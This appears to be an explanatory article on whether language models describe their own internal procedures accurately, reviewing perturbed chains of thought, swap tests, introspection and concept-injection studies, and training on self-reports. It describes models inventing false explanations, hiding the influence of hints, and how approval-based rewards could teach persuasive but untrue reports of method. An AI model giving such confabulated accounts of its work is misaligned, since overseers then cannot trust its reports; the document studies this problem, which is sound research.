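Results from the same model show why the final test needs new questions. Erasing the direction had a clear effect of 0.18 percent on the questions used to choose the design, but on the final test questions the effect was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

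Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed control means only "not established". The explanation may depend on the expert's choice through other components, or through a non-linear representation that these tests could not detect. The models may therefore still have used the real cause to produce their explanations, but none of the three encouraging results was good evidence that they did.

### When a test changes the mechanism

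Even a well-controlled experiment may not show what a model does when nobody interferes. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this when they changed written steps in GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought. The model had to add two three-digit numbers, and the researchers wrote 256 chains that did this one digit at a time. For 111 + 435, for example, the chain added 400, then 30, then 5.

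They then changed one number in a step and recorded what the model wrote next. If the chain read "611 + 30" instead of "511 + 30", a model that relied on the written number would continue with 641. Averaged across the steps, the model gave the answer that followed from the altered number 39.3 percent of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

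The model may often not use its written steps, or it may normally use them but stop relying on a step that looks wrong. To compare these interpretations, the researchers controlled the model's attention patterns for the step that adds the tens, as in "511 + 30".

| Attention while reading the altered step | Answers that followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from other altered chains | 14.7% |
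| Fixed to patterns from unaltered chains | 73.3% |

The low figure for patterns from altered chains suggests that the increase to 73.3 percent did not come only from fixing the attention. The model seems to detect the inconsistency and rely less on the altered number. Swaps inside the network are consistent with this, as the altered number had the most influence when the researchers inserted it in layers 5 to 19. With an earlier insertion, the model may still be able to adjust, and with a later one, it may already have determined what to write.

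The 73.3 percent figure may not be how often the model relies on the step in ordinary use, because forcing the model to attend to a number may give that number more influence than it normally has. Kang and colleagues found similar patterns at only a few other steps, and most of those patterns were weaker. They also studied only addition, which the model may be able to do without written steps.

Their results weaken one inference an examiner might draw from altered chains. Suppose a model reports keeping a running total, and the examiner changes 1,275 to 1,285. If the model still gives 5,050, it may have calculated the sum another way from the start, or switched methods only because it detected the error. The researchers let the model continue freely and read 60 of the resulting chains, in 73.3 percent of which it openly corrected the mistake. Such a correction shows that the model detected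 the error, but not whether it would have relied on the step if the total had been left unchanged.

### A procedure for a sound test

An examiner can guard against these problems by making the main choices before seeing the results. The steps below use a report of carrying a 1 as an example.

1. **Write down the rivals.** Describe the claimed procedure and at least one alternative precisely enough to predict outputs. Choose swaps on which they differ. Inserting the ones result of 11 + 22 into 36 + 59 should give 83 with column addition and 93 with two paths.
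2. **Fix the location and the map.** Use a separate set of sums to choose where to look for the carry and what type of map to use. Prefer a simple map, and state what it assumes about how the network stores the carry. Set the score that will count as a match.
3. **Try the test where the answer is known.** It should find a carry in one of the small networks that researchers have shown to carry. It should not find one in a network with random weights.
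4. **Run matched controls.** Repeat the same search for the rival procedure, for scrambled carry labels and for an absurd algorithm in which a carry changes the answer by some amount other than 10. The claimed procedure should fit clearly better than all of them.
5. **Measure the edits.** Record how much each swap changes the activations. If the swaps for the claimed procedure make larger changes than the controls, adjust the design on the development sums before running the final test.
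6. **Use held-out inputs of a different kind.** Test on pairs of digits that the search never used, not just on new sums with the same pairs. Run this test once and report the result, along with any earlier versions that failed.
7. **Look for side effects.** Check whether the intervention changes the model's attention or makes it correct itself. Compare the result with evidence that leaves the run alone, such as the pattern of errors on ordinary sums.

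If the match passes these controls, it supports the report for the type of sum tested, at the level of detail the swaps could distinguish. If it fails, the report is not established. To conclude the report is false, the examiner needs evidence for a rival procedure, such as answers of 93 where carrying would give 83, and that evidence has to pass the same controls.

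## Whether models can report their own procedures accurately

An examiner would need these tests less often if models usually described their procedures accurately. There are reasons to expect they don't, at least without special training. Researchers have tested this by asking models to explain methods they had just learned, and have tried to train them to report more accurately.

### Why the textbook account is the likely one

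A language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next token of existing text. When the text is "36 + 59 = 95", training strengthens whatever internal computation makes 95 more probable. The text doesn't show how to get the answer within a fixed number of layers, so the network may develop a method that no pupil would learn, such as combining an estimate near 92 with a final digit. When the text is a teacher's explanation of the same sum, training makes "carry the 1" more probable. The model therefore learns to add from answers and to explain addition from human explanations, most of which describe the school method, and this training never compares the explanation with the computation.

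Later training doesn't necessarily connect a model's report of its procedure to the procedure it used. Developers reward correct answers and responses that people find helpful, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that this favours coherent explanations that agree with what the reader already believes. Training texts also contain many examples of people describing their own thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) calls these a "playbook" that lets a model talk as if it were observing itself, whether or not it is.

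Under this explanation, a report can still be true by coincidence, because a network that really carried a 1 could learn the same textbook account from the same texts.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) cite this work in *Can LLMs Introspect?* as a reason for caution about models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adds the qualification that people may be able to report information involved in their thinking without having access to the process that produced it. For example, someone adding 36 and 59 might correctly remember thinking of 15 but not know how they got there from 6 and 9.

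The same article cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but having to describe or explain one's thinking was associated with changes in performance. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a similar concern that asking a model to explain a decision may change that decision. Because the mechanisms in people and models differ, researchers can use the human findings to choose what to test in models, but not to predict the results.

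### Asking for a method the model has just learned

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) describes a direct test. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, training them further on new examples, and the models learned to do four tasks without writing any reasoning: sorting numbers, looking up a colour through two tables, playing a small board game and solving chess puzzles. They then asked the models to justify particular answers and, in separate conversations, to explain the rules of every task except chess. Another model with access to the rules graded the explanations.

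In the table task, one table assigns numbers to Greek letters and a second assigns colours to numbers. The model receives two letters, subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and looks up the difference in the second table. If α is 14, β is 9 and the second table lists 5 as green, the answer is green. The instructions don't include the subtraction step, so the model has to learn it from examples. Both tables change every time, so the model can't memorise the answers.

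The subtraction makes a good test because the colour depends on the difference between the two numbers. If a model answers correctly but its report leaves out the difference, it has probably failed to describe its method rather than used a different one. A model could avoid subtracting, for example by looking for a number in the second table that gives 14 when added to 9. But a report detailed enough to explain the answer would still have to say how the two numbers are related.

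Overall, the researchers found that the models could not give correct reasons for their answers and made up incorrect ones instead. Training improved the models' accuracy in chess and the board game, which is played on a four-by-four grid, but did not improve their explanations. In the board game, a piece can capture only from a square whose row and column numbers add up to an even number. One model claimed instead that a move was valid if the square between the two pieces had this property.

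Sorting was a partial exception because both models could often state the rule, though they sometimes described it as alphabetical order. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge because increasing order is the obvious guess, and the conversation already contained the sorted list when a model was asked to justify its answer.

An earlier version of the table task shows how misleading such guesses can be. It used addition instead of subtraction, and the trained models correctly named the rule a substantial fraction of the time. The researchers later found that the models had guessed addition at a similar rate before any training. The relevant measure is therefore the improvement:

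evidence of learned self-knowledge = rate of correct reports after training − rate before training

If addition is the procedure named in 40 percent of a model's reports both before and after training, the difference is zero, even though 40 percent might look impressive on its own.

The researchers also let the models write out their reasoning while learning the board game, and rewarded them for good moves. Both learned to play but not to state the rules correctly. Llama began to give wrong rules, while gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it didn't know the rules.

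One objection is that the training was unusually narrow. A model that had learned to sort lists often did notably worse at a slightly different task, such as inserting a new number in the right place. A model may have trouble answering questions about knowledge tied so closely to one kind of prompt. Long training on chess moves also damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess, so their poor explanations may not show a specific lack of self-knowledge. Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones might do better.

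### Reporting how much each attribute counted

Models have done better at reporting numbers that govern their choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. One person was always choosing between flats, another between refrigerators, and so on. Each option had five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and each person had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The correct choice was the option with the higher score:

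score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each x is the value of an attribute on a common scale. The models saw 50 choices for each person but never the weights. To measure the weights each model had learned, the researchers had it make new choices and estimated which weights best explained those choices. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

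The reported weights correlated with the measured ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not explain the result. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier answers, because those were in other conversations.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the people and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Shared variance, which is the square of the correlation, increased from between 25 and 30 percent to about 55 percent. As Singh and colleagues summarise, training on reports also helped the models describe preferences they had before any fine-tuning, with accuracy rising from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other.

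These are accurate reports of quantities, but they don't describe a sequence of steps. Suppose one model works out a total score for each option and compares the totals, while another compares the options one attribute at a time and adds up the weighted differences. For options A and B, with attribute values aᵢ and bᵢ, the two methods always agree:

Σ wᵢaᵢ − Σ wᵢbᵢ = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Both models have the same weights and make the same choices, so a perfect report of the weights would be true of both, but a claim to have scored each option separately would be true only of the first.

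Singh and colleagues note that fine-tuning could have stored a separate fact about each person's preferences. The model could then produce its reports by recalling these facts rather than by observing a decision. Such a report could accurately describe a stable tendency even if the model had no access to the computation behind a particular choice.

### Explaining features and interventions

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own internals in words. They first obtained the answers using standard interpretability methods. The questions covered what a given feature responds to, how the output would change if internal activations were swapped, and how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed from the prompt.

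To see whether models have an advantage in explaining themselves, the researchers also trained other models to answer the same questions. The model being explained stayed fixed, so the explainer in the "itself" column below is a fine-tuned copy of it.

| Question | Model explained | Explained by itself | Explained by another model | Itself, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a feature responds to (score out of 100) | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
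| Output after an internal swap (exact match) | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0% |
| Answer without the hint (exact match) | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9% |

Training evidently helped a great deal. Before training, Qwen3-8B reported in only 8.6 percent of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the hint had made a difference in about two thirds of the test questions. Models in the chain-of-thought experiments also tended not to acknowledge hints, and the improvement here shows that training can reduce this tendency.

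The advantage of self-explanation is less clear. Two models closely related to Llama-3.1-8B described its features about as well as it did, scoring 77.0 and 77.1. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this to how similar the models' activations are. Singh and colleagues argue that such an advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own activations, while another model has to learn to translate them. The advantage need not involve any special ability of a model to observe itself.

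For the internal swaps, the researchers also trained explainers without showing them the activation to be inserted. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 percent, still higher than the other model's accuracy with the activation. Much of what Qwen3-8B learned must therefore have come from the question's text and general knowledge of how it tends to answer, not from reading the activation.

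Each of these questions concerns one feature or the effect of one change, not a whole procedure. But an examiner could combine predictions about swaps to test a report of several steps. For example, the examiner could ask a model what it would answer to 36 + 59 if the result of its ones column were replaced by the one from 11 + 22, then make the swap to check. Carrying would then give 83, and the two-path method would give 93. A model that reported carrying but correctly predicted 93 would have contradicted its report.

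An earlier experiment, *Looking Inward* by Binder and colleagues (2024), trained models to predict their own behaviour. On simple tasks, each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models could, but this did not hold on more complex tasks. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could succeed by working out its answer internally and describing that answer, which requires no information about how it reached the answer.

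### The dispute over introspection

Researchers disagree about whether models can observe their internal states at all. Lindsey tested this in Claude models using concept injection, which adds a pattern of activations representing a word or idea. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. The production models he tested reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

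The model answered before it had written anything that could reveal the concept, so it was not just reading its own output. Lindsey also added the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not answer yes more often, which counts against a general bias towards yes.

Another of his experiments is closer to a false procedure report. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally replied that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into activations from before the word appeared, Claude said it had intended the word and gave a reason. The reason was made up, but Claude's answer about its intention did depend on its earlier internal state.

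Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and that dependence must not run through the model's written output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not just put the state into words. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the last criterion.

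Singh and colleagues set out two conditions in May 2026. A test must require access to internal states beyond what the input reveals, and the report must come from a representation of those states, not just from a state that affects the report. They illustrate the second condition with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. The rule could detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own processing.

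Singh and colleagues first ran controls on experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. For example, earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, then shown the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input, before any layer had processed it, and these did as well as the model or better. When they used activation-based labels that did not correspond to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the more common label. The original success therefore did not require access to internal states.

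Singh and colleagues added trials to the concept injection test in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's main pattern, but they often reported these prompts as injections too. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama was near chance and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. The models may therefore be detecting that something is unusual rather than that someone has changed their activations. Singh and colleagues could not run this control on the Claude models, which had copied out a sentence correctly while also naming a concept injected over it.

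Other experiments disagree about how well models can identify an injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that two large open models could detect an injection but guessed its content, and their most common wrong guess was "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice something real and then make up what it was. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more specific information in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. When they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, about a third of the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed to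 identify nine equally likely concepts perfectly.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces how a network detects an injected concept. The concept activates one group of features, which suppresses another group that normally produces the answer "no". This is further evidence against a simple bias towards answering yes, but it does not show whether the network represents its own state, because a rule that responds to unusually large activations would also causally link the injection to the answer.

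Whether a model meets the strictest definition of introspection matters less for procedure reports, because a report can match the actual procedure even if no part of the network represents that procedure as its own. But detecting an injected thought is much easier than describing a method. A model could detect every injection and still have no information about how it combines an estimate with a final digit.

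### Whether the report and the behaviour share a cause

A more useful question for an examiner is whether a report comes from the same internal information as the behaviour it describes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau developed a test of this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026). They repeated the experiment in open Qwen3 models, using adapters, with imaginary people and random preferences. They did not train the models to report their weights.

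A model with 32 billion parameters learned to make accurate choices well before it could accurately report how it made them. At one point in training, the weights behind its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reported weights correlated with those behind its choices at only 0.25. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The delay fits the idea that models learn to do a task separately from learning to describe it, but the later rise shows that accurate reports can develop without examples of them.

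The same training taught smaller Qwen3 models to choose well but not to report accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were even negatively correlated with their behaviour. This supports the objection that the models in the sorting and board game experiment may have been too small.

To compare the causes of choices and reports, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of new adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same person's preferences and made good choices. The one built on the earlier version of the model gave inaccurate reports, while the one built on the later version gave accurate reports. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much each of its parts contributed to choices and to reports, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. This similarity is close to 1 if choices and reports depend on the same parts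 in similar proportions.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate group, contributions to both choices and reports peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate group, contributions to reports also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choices peaked at layer 49. The information behind the choices may therefore have been available too late for the parts of the network that produce reports to use it.

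Two interventions support this. When the researchers switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, models that reported inaccurately needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as models that reported accurately to recover the same share of the other task's behaviour. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model, which forced it to store the preferences early, made its reports markedly more accurate than training the later layers as well.

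The test distinguishes the groups but not individual models. The standard deviation among accurate reporters was 0.26, so an accurate reporter one standard deviation below its group's average would have a similarity of 0.08, the same as the average inaccurate reporter. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but does not depend on the cause of its behaviour. In the main comparison, the groups also differed in how long the underlying model had been trained, which could explain some of the difference in similarity.

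The test's main advantage is that the examiner doesn't have to understand the report. But these models reported five weights rather than steps, which is the test's main limitation for procedure reports. A model could use the same stored weights to choose and to report, and still misdescribe how it combined them. For 36 + 59, a similar comparison could show whether Claude's explanation draws on the features that produced 95, but not whether the explanation describes them correctly.

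### What training on reports rewards

Training could also make false reports harder to detect. Suppose a person or another model scores each report after seeing only the question, the answer and the report:

reward = R(question, answer, report)

If the claimed procedure P and a rival Q give the same answer, a report of P gets the same reward whichever one the model used. The model can therefore get more reward by describing P more convincingly, even if it always uses Q. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, so human approval of an explanation is a poor substitute for measuring the procedure.

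Checking some of the facts in a report only partly helps. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* proposes training a chess model with a judge that checks whether its explanations correctly describe the board and the effects of its moves. This would penalise the model for inventing a piece, but it could describe every piece correctly and still misstate why it chose the move. The researchers recognise that their proposal assumes a person could follow the model's real reasoning, and they suggest testing the trained model on other kinds of self-description.

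A safer reward compares the report with an independent measurement of the procedure:

reward = R(report, measured procedure)

Plunkett and colleagues could do this because they had chosen the weights themselves, and Li, Guo and colleagues could because they had observed the effects of making swaps and removing hints. But measurement errors will also affect the training. When Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that had received the lowest score, they attributed about 44 percent of the failures to poor reference labels and about 27 percent to clear errors by the explainer. If a swap test produces a false match, rewarding agreement with it could likewise teach a model to report carrying when it doesn't carry.

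Belinda Li, the first author of that work, describes two further problems in *Introspective Interpretability*. A model can answer some questions about itself with simple rules, such as assuming that "Paris" matters more than "the" in a sentence about capitals. Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, so explanations that were initially correct may become false. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about the second problem. After models were trained on fixed explanations, their reports followed their changed behaviour better than the outdated explanations, although nobody had trained them on the changes.

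Li also proposes the reverse, training a model's behaviour to match its explanations. A model that claimed to carry a 1 would learn to carry it. Rewarding only matching answers would have no effect here, because the model's answers already match those of the claimed procedure. The reward would have to depend on inputs where the two procedures give different answers, or on measurements inside the network. Developers would also need to keep at least one such measurement out of training, to check whether the model had adopted the procedure or had only learned to pass the training tests.
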